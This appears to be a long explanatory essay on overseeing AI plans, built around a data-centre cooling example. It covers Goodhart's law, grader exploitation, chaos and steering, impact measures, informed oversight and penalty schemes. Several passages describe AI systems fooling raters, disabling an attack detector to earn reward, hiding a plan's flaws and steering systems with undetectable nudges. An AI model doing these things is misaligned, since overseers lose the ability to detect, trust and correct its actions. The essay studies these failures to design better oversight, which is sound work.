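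Regressional Goodhart occurs when a measure only partly tracks the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. The tallest candidates will usually be good, but not as good as their height suggests. This effect is much the same as the optimizer's curse, and by itself it is more likely to disappoint than to cause a disaster.

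Extremal Goodhart happens when the search leaves the range in which the measure tracked the goal. Within the range operators have tried, a cooling system with a little less spare capacity may be cheaper and just as reliable. A plan that removes nearly all the spare capacity is outside that range, and the system's reliability may be completely different. *Embedded Agency* notes that typical outputs avoid this failure, but optimising too hard leads away from them. The failure is also harder to anticipate, because the evidence from ordinary plans is reassuring.

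In causal Goodhart, the measure is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies what happens when a system optimises a learned imitation of human ratings, gives answer length as an example. Longer answers may be better because informative answers tend to be long, but selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better. Similarly, well-built data centres may need little maintenance, but cutting the maintenance budget won't make a data centre well built.

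In adversarial Goodhart, someone works to exploit the measure. A contractor who knows the operator checks invoices can keep the invoices clean, and a sufficiently capable AI system could do something similar to its overseer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* says the models in its experiments weren't powerful enough for such strategies and advises caution about extrapolating from those experiments. Later experiments have trained language models for human approval and looked for misleading answers.

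The harm from optimising a measure also depends on how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further becomes useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it becomes harmful. They prove that the difference depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. Long tails, where enormous gaps are rare but not vanishingly rare, favour Goodhart's law. An overseer will find this hard to check, because enormous gaps are by definition too rare to appear in a modest sample of plans.

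Leaving something out of the score can by itself link high scores to harm. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) describes work by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell which formalises the idea that the result can be catastrophic when an AI uses resources optimally for a goal that omits some human preferences. In the cooling plan, if the score counts electricity and server temperature but not the state of the river, heating the river doesn't lower the score, and any plan that uses more of the river's capacity to absorb heat has an advantage.

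### Do unforeseen effects cancel out?

Philosophers have long debated whether people can ignore the consequences they can't foresee. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman argued that if the rightness of an act depends on all its consequences, people are almost always clueless about what is right. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman. This seems good, but many generations later one of her descendants is Adolf Hitler. Small acts can also affect who meets whom and therefore who is born, so an act's foreseeable effects may be a tiny part of the total.

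One reply is that the unforeseeable effects cancel out. The woman's descendants might just as easily have included someone who prevented a war, so the bandit can ignore both possibilities and base his decision on the effects he can foresee. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), largely accepts this when the possibilities really are symmetrical. She thinks cases are harder when there are systematic reasons to expect unseen effects in each direction and no clear way to weigh them. For instance, saving children's lives in a poor country may change the size of its population, which could help or hurt later generations through several mechanisms.

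Neither philosopher was discussing optimisers, but their debate provides a fairly precise answer to Dai. Unforeseen harms cancel when comparing two plans if they are equally likely under both. This is often reasonable to assume for everyday choices. The bandit's reasons for sparing the woman had nothing to do with her remote descendants. But if a search chose plan A over plan B because A scored higher, and hidden harm raises the score, then A is more likely to be harmful, even if the overseer can see no difference between them. She can treat unforeseen effects as cancelling only if the plan wasn't selected in a way that favoured them.

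An overseer often won't know whether the search favoured plans with hidden harm. Such harm might save money in some plans and cost money in others, which puts her in something like Greaves's harder case. She is at least better placed than Lenman's bandit, because she can ask what the score was, how many plans the system considered and where the savings came from. If nobody can explain why the winning plan is so much cheaper than the next hundred, she has some reason to be suspicious.

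### Should an AI aim for a high rating at all?

Scoring plans by the overseer's opinion is the most direct way to link the score to hidden harm. Only the harms she notices will lower her rating, and a plan that misleads her may get a higher rating than any honest one. In a 2022 series of essays, Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argued that people shouldn't build AI systems that aim for high ratings from an overseer.

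Turner considers designs with an actor, which proposes plans, and a grader, which rates them. Suppose people want diamonds and the grader predicts how many diamonds each plan would produce. An actor that works exactly as intended then aims for high predictions and pursues diamonds only as a means to them. It would choose a plan that makes the grader wrongly predict a trillion diamonds over one that would really produce a million. As the actor gets better at its job, it searches harder for mistakes in the grader. Turner thinks it would be foolish to build a machine whose parts work against each other like this, and that adding more or cleverer graders wouldn't remove the conflict.

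Turner's argument applies to Arthur, the agent that takes whichever action Hugh would rate most highly. He accepts that the problem would be fairly mild if Arthur had only a few actions to choose from. But if an action could be three paragraphs of English, he expects that a smart agent would find some that exploit Hugh's judgement.

To explain the alternative, Turner imagines a mother whose son is goofing off at school. She could make him care about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard, or she could make him care about working hard. Only the first child benefits from fooling her. The second can still make bad mistakes. For example, a correspondent suggested that he might read some popular neuroscience and ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him more diligent. Turner agreed that this could happen, but said the child isn't looking for errors in his own judgement and would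 want to avoid them.

Turner is arguing against a finished system whose purpose is to get its plans rated highly, not against rating an AI's behaviour during training. He thinks a system can learn to care about diamonds from such ratings without coming to care about the ratings themselves.

Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, agreed that this risk is important but asked what the alternative was and why it would be safer. Any useful AI will select strongly for something when it chooses its plans. If people try to instil the right goal directly, they may instil a slightly wrong one. The mother might end up with a son who values challenging work and keeps enrolling in harder courses and getting worse grades. An overseer who mistakes pictures of diamonds for diamonds during training may produce an AI that seeks pictures. In Shah's view, people would still need good oversight to notice such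 mistakes.

Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect. Someone who likes sweets will still like them after losing a few of the habits that make up that preference, because nothing is searching for inputs that would break it. Shah replied that the worrying errors are of a different kind. If an AI's goal is pictures of diamonds, it will put all its ability into producing pictures, and a search for the best plan will lead to pictures without diamonds just as surely as a search for the highest rating would lead to a plan that doesn't deserve it.

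They also disagreed about how good a grader has to be. Turner was about 95% confident that people won't train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is reasonably smarter. Shah thought the grader only needed to be robust against the particular actor it faces, and that a good grader would see the reasoning behind each plan and perhaps the actor's whole training history. Neither had experiments to settle this, and Turner's percentages are his own judgement. Turner's view on this point looks stronger for human overseers, who would see much less than Shah's grader and might be less intelligent than the actor.

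Turner also observed that people think of a few plans and take the best instead of searching every possible plan, so they rarely meet one that exploits their worst blind spots. Shah replied that considering only two or three plans isn't safe in itself, because it matters how someone came up with them. Another commenter said that the more widely he searches in his own thinking, the more likely he is to find an unusually good plan, but also to fool himself. Some proposals deliberately try to limit the search. Quantilizers, for example, pick at random from the better plans instead of taking the very best.

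## What does sensitivity to small changes imply about foreseeing and steering consequences?

A chemist could have foreseen the corroding pipes in the cooling plan, and an ecologist could have foreseen the algal bloom. But no one could foresee some other consequences, not even the system that proposed the plan, because differences too small to measure can grow into large ones, as they do in weather. Writers on AI have drawn two lessons from this sensitivity. One is that even a superintelligent system couldn't carry out a long, intricate plan, and the other is that such a system could steer events with very small pushes. Both are partly right, and they matter to an overseer for different reasons.

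### How quickly errors grow

*Sensitive dependence* is the property of chaotic systems by which small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. If two atmospheres differ by a single gust of wind, their weather will be almost the same tomorrow and quite unrelated some weeks later. Mathematicians call the average rate of growth the Lyapunov exponent, λ. While an error is still small, its size after time t is roughly the initial error times e^(λt). The prediction horizon T is the time it takes to reach the largest error that a forecaster will tolerate:

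T = (1/λ) × ln(tolerated error / initial error)

Suppose temperature errors double every day, so that λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per day. A forecaster who starts with an error of 0.02 degrees and tolerates 2 degrees has a horizon of about 6.6 days. Measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the horizon by only ten days, to about 16.6. Another thousandfold improvement would add another ten. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, describe this as a logarithmic return on reducing uncertainty. Once her model of the atmosphere is accurate, thinking harder doesn't help, because intelligence can't replace missing measurements. She also can't remove the initial error completely, because heat and quantum effects disturb everything at small scales.

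The real atmosphere may be harder to predict than the formula implies. Errors in small features such as individual clouds grow faster than errors in large ones, so each improvement in measurement may extend the forecast by less than the one before. Suppose the first halving of the initial error extends the forecast by one day, and each further halving adds 90% as much time as the previous one. Then no number of halvings can extend it by more than ten days in total. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) call this accelerating growth the "real" butterfly effect in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. They say it sets the upper limit on how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted, but add that researchers still debate how much it matters in practice.

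Most estimates of that limit are around two weeks. In an article from Penn State, the atmospheric scientist Kerry Emanuel, who co-wrote a study of it, gives that figure and says nobody can forecast beyond some horizon, even in principle. According to the summary of *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020), a nearly perfect model that started with a tenth of today's error would extend forecasts by at most five days. Žagar and Szunyogh questioned the methods behind this estimate. Some simulations put the limit at 17 days in the mid-latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

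A more recent experiment suggests that the limit could be higher still. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used the actual weather of 2020 to work out which starting states would have produced the best forecasts from GraphCast, an AI weather model. Their adjustments to the starting states were about as large as ordinary errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere, and reduced the average error at ten days by 86%. The adjusted forecasts kept some skill for 33 days.

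Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because choosing the starting states required knowing what happened next. Some of the adjustments probably also compensated for GraphCast's mistakes. At four days, they cut its error by 62%, but they cut the error of a second model, Pangu-Weather, by only 21%. The experiment is a reason to doubt that weather is inherently unpredictable beyond two weeks, but it doesn't give forecasters a way to predict it that far ahead.

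### Some things stay predictable

How far ahead people can predict depends on what they are trying to predict. A forecaster can't say whether it will rain on the data centre on 14 August in three years' time, but can say that August will probably be warmer than February. Heninger and Johnson note that people can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system even when they can't predict its path. This can fail because the statistics themselves may drift unpredictably, or because the system may settle into one of several patterns depending on how it starts.

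Leaving out detail can improve a forecast. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained AI models on a simplified atmosphere with 8 large, slow variables and 256 small, fast ones. The model given only widely spaced snapshots of the large variables forecast them about seven times as accurately as the model given everything, and its large-scale errors grew about eight times more slowly. It had learned the average effect of the small variables without taking on their fast-growing errors. The researchers found something similar in Pangu-Weather, which has versions with different time steps. The version that moves forward a day at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for the version that moves an hour at a time.

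So an overseer shouldn't assume that a more detailed simulation of a plan is a better guide to its consequences. A rough estimate of the river's average summer temperature could be more reliable than a simulation of every eddy. But predicting extreme days may require different detail from predicting ordinary ones. AI weather models do poorly on unprecedented extremes, such as the record heatwave that would take down the data centre. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask whether this is partly because the models lack small-scale detail.

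### Does chaos defeat intricate plans?

*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, applies these limits to a kind of story about superintelligence. In these stories, an AI system confined to a box makes a remark that slightly changes its keeper's tone of voice in her next conversation. This sets off a sequence of events too complicated for people to follow, which ends with the system having factories that can kill everyone. AI Impacts calls this sort of argument ridiculous because the plan has to pass through something chaotic at some point, and no intelligence could predict the outcome.

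Jeffrey Heninger, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, illustrates the limit with an idealised game of pinball. A ball bounces without friction between three round bumpers, each with a radius of 2 centimetres, that stand 5 centimetres apart. Because the bumpers are curved, two balls that hit one at slightly different points leave at different angles and keep separating until they reach the next. Heninger shows that each bounce multiplies the uncertainty in the ball's position by at least five:

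uncertainty after N bounces ≥ 5^N × initial uncertainty

If the player knows where the ball starts to within the width of an atom, the uncertainty after 12 bounces is about 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a bumper, so she can't tell whether the ball will hit the next one. If she knows its starting position only to within a tenth of a millimetre, she can predict about three bounces. A millionfold improvement in precision lets her predict fewer than nine more bounces.

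AI Impacts compares planning a pinball shot with many bounces to playing noughts and crosses. A superintelligence could do little better than people at either, but for the pinball shot this is because planning it is too hard for anyone.

In a related argument, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman say that intelligence is less of an advantage for long-term goals than for short-term ones. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They conclude that people using narrow AI systems could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts thinks that is unlikely, because finding good rules of thumb for an unpredictable world also takes skill, and people are bad at many things that don't seem unpredictable.

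Sensitivity to small changes is somewhat reassuring for an overseer, because a plan that works only if a stranger reacts in one particular way to one particular remark next spring will probably fail. The search that produced a plan also can't have selected it for effects that no one, including the planner, could foresee, so the overseer can usually treat those effects as cancelling out when she compares two plans. But an intricate plan that fails can still do harm, because its early steps happen even if the last one doesn't.

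### Planning around the unpredictable

Critics replied that chaos limits people as well as machines, yet people have walked on the Moon and survived winters in Antarctica. If the existence of chaotic systems showed that a superintelligence couldn't make ambitious plans, it would show the same about humans. Chaos would limit a superintelligence to just above human ability only if people had already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world. Nobody has shown that, and the continuing progress of science suggests otherwise.

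Heninger's own example gives the critics some support. He acknowledges that professional pinball players do well by keeping the ball away from the chaotic part of the table. They catch it on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, and repeat. The writer Gwern Branwen points out that they can go for days without losing a ball. The 12-bounce limit is correct, but it is a poor guide to how many points someone can score. A player could also cheat, as in a chess game played in a real room, for example by steering the ball with a magnet.

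I think this is the main weakness in using chaos as a reassurance.

An optimiser that estimates its own chances of success will give a low score to any plan that needs a long series of events to go exactly right. The plans that reach the overseer will therefore mostly be ones that work despite small changes in circumstances, and if such a plan includes a harm, those changes won't prevent it.

### Steering without seeing far ahead

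Chaos is also less of an obstacle to someone who can act more than once. Small errors grow quickly in a chaotic system, but so do the effects of small deliberate changes. In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published a method that exploits this. A chaotic system keeps passing close to cycles that it could in principle repeat forever, but it never stays on one because the slightest deviation grows. The controller picks one of these cycles and waits until the system comes near it. She then measures how far off the system is and slightly changes an adjustable setting so that the deviation shrinks. On the next pass she measures and adjusts again.

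A standard one-variable example shows how small the adjustments can be. Suppose a number x changes each round according to this rule:

next x = 3.9 × x × (1 − x)

Left alone, x jumps around chaotically between about 0.1 and 0.98. If it were exactly 1 − 1/3.9, or about 0.7436, it would stay there, but any small deviation from that value switches sides and becomes about 1.9 times as large each round. If the controller finds that x is 0.001 too high and does nothing, it will be about 0.0019 too low in the next round. She can cancel this by raising the 3.9 to 3.91 for one round, an increase of about 0.25 per cent.

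Her measurements don't have to be perfect. If she misjudges x by 0.0001, it will be off by about 0.0002 in the next round, and she can correct that too. She never needs to predict more than one round ahead. But if she stops correcting while x is off by 0.001, the deviation will reach 0.1 in about seven rounds.

In 2022 Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun tried a related approach on a three-variable model of convection that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz made famous as an example of chaos. A plot of the model's states looks like a butterfly. The state circles on one wing and crosses to the other at irregular times. Miyoshi and Sun treated one run of the model as the real weather, observed it with random errors, and made several forecasts from their observations. When a forecast showed the state crossing over, they added small nudges to prevent it. When they forecast further ahead, they could use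 nudges smaller than 3% of the observation error to keep the state on their chosen wing.

This shows that effective control can be nearly invisible, since someone watching the model with the same instruments couldn't have told any single nudge from the noise. It doesn't show that anyone can steer a storm, because the atmosphere has far more than three variables.

Longer forecasts allowed smaller nudges, which fits a more general point from one of Heninger's critics that fast reactions, good predictions and strong interventions can partly replace one another. Fusion reactors, for example, confine turbulent plasma with control systems that are fairly simple but react very quickly. Some methods don't need measurements. A rigid pendulum will balance upside down if a motor shakes its pivot up and down fast enough, because the shaking makes the upright position stable. AI Impacts accepts that cloud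 seeding gives people partial control of the weather, but says that controlling it would mean adjusting the inputs every day as new uncertainty builds up.

### Approving a policy instead of an action

This kind of control usually depends on repeated measurement and correction, so no one can list all the actions in advance. The overseer has to approve a rule for responding to future measurements instead. Google's cooling system acts every five minutes, or more than 300,000 times over a three-year plan. An operator who checked the first hundred decisions would learn only how the system behaves in that week's weather.

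She could learn more by asking what the system measures, how often, what state it acts to maintain and how it responds when a sensor fails. The harm may come from the target state. Suppose the system keeps a stretch of river at the temperature that suits its chillers by making thousands of slight changes to the discharge. No single change would worry an ecologist, and a rule requiring human approval for large actions would never apply. The operator would need to look at the combined effect of the changes.

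She also needs to know what happens when the control stops. An off switch is less reassuring if the system is holding something in a state that wouldn't last long without control. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of attempts to build AI systems that change the world as little as possible, gives the example of a self-driving car that would crash if it stopped acting just before a bend. Approving a controller therefore means approving a safe way to stop it, or accepting that it may have to run indefinitely.

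Because steering requires feedback, an overseer can limit it by restricting the feedback a system gets. A system that gives one answer and then loses contact with the world can't correct its course. If it has only one chance to nudge a chaotic process, it must rely on prediction, with all the limits that apply to predictions. However, this restriction also prevents the system from doing jobs that need correction, including most of the work of cooling a building.

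### Other people can push back

Even with good feedback, a small nudge may have little effect if someone else is controlling the same system. In a discussion of Heninger and Johnson's essay, one commenter claimed that someone can steer a sensitive system with arbitrarily weak influence if they know its state and dynamics well enough. Another objected that a much less intelligent controller with a tighter feedback loop could cancel that influence.

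If a deviation doubles every day, one unit grows to about 1,000 in ten days. But if somebody measures the deviation each day and removes 60% of it, it shrinks by a fifth each day and is about a tenth of a unit after ten days. That person doesn't need to know who caused the deviation or why. Thermostats correct the temperature of buildings in this way, and maintenance crews, accountants and courts do something similar more slowly.

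The objector added that agents can protect themselves by making some decisions at random, in a way others can't influence. They might also recover once the nudging ends. If an AI system had to keep intervening to hold someone in a particular frame of mind, a holiday in the countryside might free them.

This is a good reason to doubt stories in which one remark brings down a civilisation. But the argument depends on somebody measuring the right thing and being able to correct it. Nobody regulates the weather, and the town downstream may not monitor the river closely enough to notice a slow change. The objector also made an exception for interventions that disable the other controllers. An overseer should therefore closely examine any step in a plan that switches off an alarm, replaces an inspector or makes a measurement less frequent, even if the step saves money and has no other obvious effect.

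### Penalising side effects in a chaotic world

Some researchers have tried to reduce the amount that people need to foresee by giving AI systems a general reason to avoid side effects. An *impact measure* is a formula for how much a plan changes the world compared with some baseline, such as a world in which nobody switched the system on. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write the system's goal as:

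U = u − μR

Here u is the score for the task, R is the measured impact, and μ sets how heavily R counts against u. The hope is that an operator wouldn't have to list the river, the pipes and everything else she cares about, because a plan that damaged them would have a large R.

Chaos makes R hard to define. Suppose R counts the air molecules that end up somewhere other than where they would have been without the plan. Running a fan for a minute will eventually displace almost every molecule in the atmosphere, and so will deliberately causing a hurricane. Both plans receive the maximum penalty, and subtracting the same penalty from every plan's score doesn't change which plan ranks highest. Arbital's *Low impact* calls this problem chaotic permissiveness. Since the system will disturb all the air whatever it does, the penalty gives it no reason to avoid arranging the air in whatever way suits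 its task.

Tests may not reveal the problem. While a system has a crude model of the world, most of its actions seem to affect only a few things, and the penalty works as intended. A more capable version may realise that every action affects the weather, and the penalty then makes no difference. Arbital also describes the opposite failure, in which a system tries so hard to avoid the penalty that it builds machinery to control the weather and keep its later actions from disturbing it.

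Daniel Filan, an alignment researcher, turned this into two test cases about cooling a data centre. In the first, the system can do nothing, cool the building normally or start a new ice age. The ice age cools the data centre more efficiently and disturbs air molecules no more than normal cooling does. A measure could distinguish these plans by recording average conditions in each region instead of the motion of each molecule.

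In Filan's second case, any action changes where hurricanes occur but leaves their total number about the same. Normal cooling happens to send some of them to uninhabited land of little economic value. The system could instead direct them at industrial countries, which would then emit less greenhouse gas, making the data centre easier to cool. A measure that counts only hurricanes would not detect this change.

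| What the measure records | Normal cooling | Ice age | Aimed hurricanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of every air molecule | Maximum impact | Maximum impact | Maximum impact |
| World temperature and number of hurricanes | Low | High | Low |
| World temperature and each city's chance of a hurricane | Low | High | High |

An impact measure that describes the world too finely makes every plan look equally bad, and one that describes it too coarsely hides targeted harm. Naiff and Goel imagine a system that works out that its actions will slightly unbalance the Earth and noticeably shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If impact means the amount of mass that ends up somewhere else, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial by comparison. To avoid this, a measure has to reflect what people care about, which its designers had hoped not to have to specify.

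### Counting only what the system can predict

Armstrong and Levinstein propose describing the world with millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing figures from the Shanghai stock exchange. Their measure then compares the probabilities of different values with the system on and with it off. For a single event, a simplified version is:

impact = |P(event if the system is on) − P(event if the system is off)|

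Suppose each coastal city has a 2% chance of a hurricane this season. Normal cooling will change which cities are hit, but the system can't predict how, so its estimate for every city stays at 2% and the impact is zero. If the system deliberately steers a hurricane towards one city and raises that city's chance to 90%, the impact is 0.88. Chaos helps here because, as Armstrong and Levinstein point out, a system's difficulty in predicting such events separates its small accidental effects from the larger deliberate ones that people want to prevent.

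Naiff and Goel agree that a measure should count predictable impact. Arbital describes the idea as worrying because it seems to confuse what a system knows with what it does. Such a measure might, for example, treat releasing a poison as acceptable as long as nobody could tell who would be hurt.

The answer depends on which events the measure records. Suppose the poison raises each of a million people's risk of death by one in 100,000. If the measure includes only the largest change for any individual, the measured impact will be 0.00001, even though the poison can be expected to kill ten people. Including the number of deaths in the region would capture the harm, but someone has to think of including it, and the system has to predict it honestly and competently. If the system never modelled the poison's effects, the measured impact would be zero.

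A designer could also define impact as what the system causes. However, *Causation Beyond Manipulation* argues that theories of causation disagree sharply about chaotic systems, and that there may be no definite answer to whether a butterfly's flap causes a distant tornado. A designer who told a system to minimise the harm it causes would leave that question to the system.

Naiff and Goel also describe measures that don't rely on a list of features. One is how much an action changes the system's own ability to achieve a range of other goals. Knocking over a vase, for example, makes it harder to achieve any goal that involves the vase. In a discussion of this proposal, a sceptic replied that choosing the goals is effectively the same as choosing a list of features. If the goals are too different from what people care about, the measure may miss serious harm or rule out nearly every action.

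An imperfect measure could still be useful to an overseer. Arbital suggests using one to show operators a plan's largest effects in order of size, so they know what to ask about. The data centre operator, whose checklist didn't include the river, would then see a predicted rise in the river's temperature near the top of the list. This use is less demanding than relying on the measure to stop every harmful plan, but the list can include only effects the system predicts.

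### A breakfast that decides an election

Armstrong and Levinstein illustrate accidental impact with an AI system that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, and partly because of this he votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. They argue that the breakfast shouldn't count as high impact, because all sorts of minor things could have swung an election that close.

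Filan is less sure. In his version, the voter would eat apricots and vote for Alice if the system weren't there. But he would prefer biscuits, and if he gets them he will vote for Bob. Armstrong and Levinstein's reasoning implies that the system should make the biscuits. Filan worries about systems that can influence many close calls. One breakfast may not matter much, but a system that tipped thousands of evenly balanced decisions in the same direction could reshape important parts of society without ever doing anything unusual.

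Filan also discusses a variant, suggested by Armstrong, in which only the AI system can make a breakfast so extraordinarily good that it would change the vote. An ordinary cook could not have had the same effect. Filan tentatively thinks the system should make a normal breakfast, and he thinks this counts in favour of apricots in the original case.

Specifying what the system knows resolves some of the disagreement, because the breakfast counts as harmless only if the system can't predict its effect. If the voter is unpredictable, the system's estimate of Alice's chances is the same whatever it cooks, and the probability measure correctly shows no impact. If the system knows that biscuits will elect Bob, serving them moves his chance of winning from almost 0% to almost 100%, which the same measure counts as an enormous impact.

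An overseer who looks at the menu can't tell these cases apart. In another discussion of impact measures, a researcher warned that AI systems, unlike people, might be able to cause butterfly effects on purpose, and would have a reason to do so if the penalty didn't count them. Someone suggested in reply inspecting the system itself for signs that it was optimising parts of the world it shouldn't care about, such as the outcome of an election, but acknowledged that this might require several advances in philosophy, including a better understanding of what optimisation is.

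### Is society chaotic?

The comparison with weather is much less secure for plans that mainly affect people. AI Impacts notes that many of the best examples of chaos involve fluids, because scientists understand fluids well enough to prove that their motion is chaotic. Traffic might be chaotic at some rates of flow, but city planners try to prevent those. Complicated food webs can probably be chaotic, though it is hard to distinguish chaos in the animal populations from the effects of a chaotic environment. Markets probably involve some chaos too, but AI Impacts thinks "anti-inductive" describes them better, meaning that people look for patterns and trade on them until the patterns disappear.

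Single neurons and small networks in the brain can also behave chaotically, and errors in predicting them typically grow on a timescale of less than a second. Much of people's behaviour is still easy to forecast, because some brain activity isn't chaotic and some of the chaos has predictable statistics. AI Impacts suggests that the unpredictable part would make people harder to manipulate, because an AI system couldn't rehearse a conversation on an accurate copy of someone's brain. Critics answered that human manipulators already do well without such a copy.

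For most social plans, then, nobody has an established value of λ to put into the horizon formula. A health ministry can't use the formula to tell whether the effects of paying hospitals per patient become unforeseeable after two years or after twenty. Those effects may be hard to predict for reasons other than chaos, perhaps because the ministry lacks information that the hospitals have or because managers change their behaviour once they understand the payments. Better measurement improves forecasts only slightly in a chaotic system, but asking a few hospital managers what they would do might greatly improve the ministry's forecast.

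Chaos justifies scepticism about a plan that promises an exact result at the end of a long chain of events, and it is a reason to expect that any ambitious plan will need monitoring and correction. It does not imply that the harms in the cooling plan were unforeseeable. The pipes corrode slowly and steadily, and the contractor dumps coolant every time he services the chillers. A system with the right data could predict both problems years ahead, however unpredictable the weather is, but an operator who assumed that nobody could have known would have no reason to ask the system about them.

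## How much must the overseer know of what the system knows?

The cooling system might predict that the new water chemistry will corrode the pipes when the operator has no idea. Finding a cleverer operator doesn't always solve this problem, as a case Paul Christiano described in 2016 shows. An AI system writes critical essays using a large library, and an overseer rewards essays that are good and original. She may be a better critic than the system, but she has time to look at only a small fraction of the books. If the system copies from one of them, it can identify the source, while she would have to search the library for it. Christiano called this the informed oversight problem.

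### Why intelligence isn't enough

Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives a formal version. Agent A produces an output y, and overseer B gives it a reward, B(y). The output's true value is U(y). B's reward is an *efficient* estimate relative to A if A, using everything it knows, has no reason to think the reward is too high or too low:

A's best guess of U(y) = B(y), for every output y that A considers

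When this holds, the output that earns the most is also the one A expects to be best, so A can't gain by exploiting B's mistakes. But B can be more intelligent than A and still fail to meet the condition, because A may think of something while choosing y that never occurs to B.

Arbital illustrates this with a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose B wants the function's output for a number that begins with 111. A picks such a number, applies the function and gives B the result. If the rest of the number has 100 binary digits, B would need about 40 billion years to try every possibility at a trillion per second. She can't tell A's output from a random string, however intelligent she is, so she has to give both the same reward.

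A can solve this problem by revealing the starting number, because B can then repeat the calculation. But suppose B asks A for a random string, not one calculated from a starting number. A could prove that it cheated by revealing the number it used, but it has no comparable way to prove that it was honest. A commenter on the entry concluded that the difficulty is getting an agent to produce the arguments against its own output. Hidden harm usually raises the same difficulty, because a plan's flaws are easier to prove than its safety.

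Letting the overseer see more may not help much either. In a later example of Christiano's, someone rewards an AI system whenever she concludes that nobody has attacked her network. She can watch every bit that crosses the network, but she learns almost nothing from them unless she understands what they do. The system can therefore earn its reward by disabling her attack detector, much as the defender in Dai's example fooled her own. The system learned how networks behave from a large amount of training data. She could study the same data, but she might not find everything in it that the system did.

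### Refusing whatever the overseer doesn't understand

Wei Dai asked why the overseer couldn't just give a low rating to any action whose rationale she didn't understand. That would limit the system to actions she understands, but it sounds safe.

Christiano's first objection was that it would rule out too many useful actions. Some actions reliably work even though it is very hard to find out why, and he thinks people depend on such regularities all the time. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he imagined an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an inscrutable argument about physics. Refusing the design means "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do". More help might let the overseer understand this design eventually, but by then a more capable system would be proposing designs she still couldn't follow.

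Dai suggested that the overseer could approve such actions based on their past results, but Christiano answered that the system may know those results only looked good.

He also doubted that anyone could apply the rule consistently. Any action may have many consequences that people fully understand and many that they don't, and nobody can rule out the second kind. The cooling operator understands why a cheaper contractor lowers the bill, so the rule would let her approve him, even though he dumps coolant.

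I think this objection matters more than the lost savings. An operator can decide that the extra safety is worth losing a few savings, but a rule that approves harmful plans with simple explanations doesn't provide that safety.

### Asking for the reasons

If A's thoughts are the problem, B could try to read them, though Arbital notes that B would need to understand something about how A's mind works. Many AI systems now write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which makes it easier to read, but the written steps are another output and may leave out something that affected the plan.

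The overseer could also demand an explanation and reward the system for a good one. A commenter in Dai's discussion with Christiano described a system that would defeat this by searching, as a lobbyist might, for plans that serve a malicious goal and also look good when accompanied by a normal explanation. Dai thought further training would favour a similar system that gave more weight to looking good and less to the malicious goal. The commenter agreed in theory but said training doesn't guarantee this in practice. Christiano added that a system may know things from complicated patterns in its training data that no hint or explanation could convey to the overseer.

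Even a system without a malicious goal has a reason to withhold a damaging explanation. Suppose an overseer would give a plan 10 points at first sight but only 2 if she understood it, and she adds 3 points for an informative explanation. The system gets 5 points if it explains the plan and 10 if it doesn't.

In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, William Saunders proposes that the overseer rate a plan before reading its explanation, using what it has learned from all earlier explanations. The system gets 13 points the first time it presents the plan and explains what is wrong with it. The next time, the overseer already knows about the flaw, so the same plan gets 2 points and the explanation gets none. The system therefore has no reason to hide the flaw or use it again.

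This is much like paying a hacker to report security holes. The overseer rewards a harmful plan once, so it should not carry the plan out. The overseer must also generalise from each explanation to similar plans, or the system could collect a new reward for every slight variation. Saunders acknowledges that a system may learn to carry out a deceptive strategy before it learns to explain it, and that nobody could detect the problem in the meantime.

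### Rare checks and large penalties

Saunders's other proposal doesn't require the system to explain anything. In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, he borrows a principle from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in 1789 that punishments should be larger when they are less certain. If an overseer catches a forbidden action with probability p, the system expects to lose by it whenever:

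penalty > reward / p

Suppose the library has 10,000 books and the overseer compares each essay with 10 of them, chosen at random. She has a 0.1% chance of checking the book that the system copied. If a copied essay earns one point, any penalty above 1,000 points makes copying lose points on average. With a penalty of 2,000, the system loses an average of about one point per copied essay, even though she will almost never catch it.

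This solves the plagiarism problem elegantly, but only if the system understands the rule. A system that learns only from its own rewards could copy 500 essays and still have about a 61% chance of never being penalized. Mistaken accusations are also a problem, because if the check wrongly flags one honest essay in 2,000, the average reward for an honest essay is zero.

Saunders describes some subtler side effects. To avoid copying by accident, a system may write about an obscure blog post instead of Shakespeare, because so many books already discuss him. It may also prefer actions that would be harder to detect if they turned out to be forbidden. Adjusting the penalty to the chance of detecting each action would remove that preference, but this chance is hard to calculate. Saunders suggests using a low estimate of it, which would still deter actions the system knows are forbidden but would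 leave the system somewhat overcautious.

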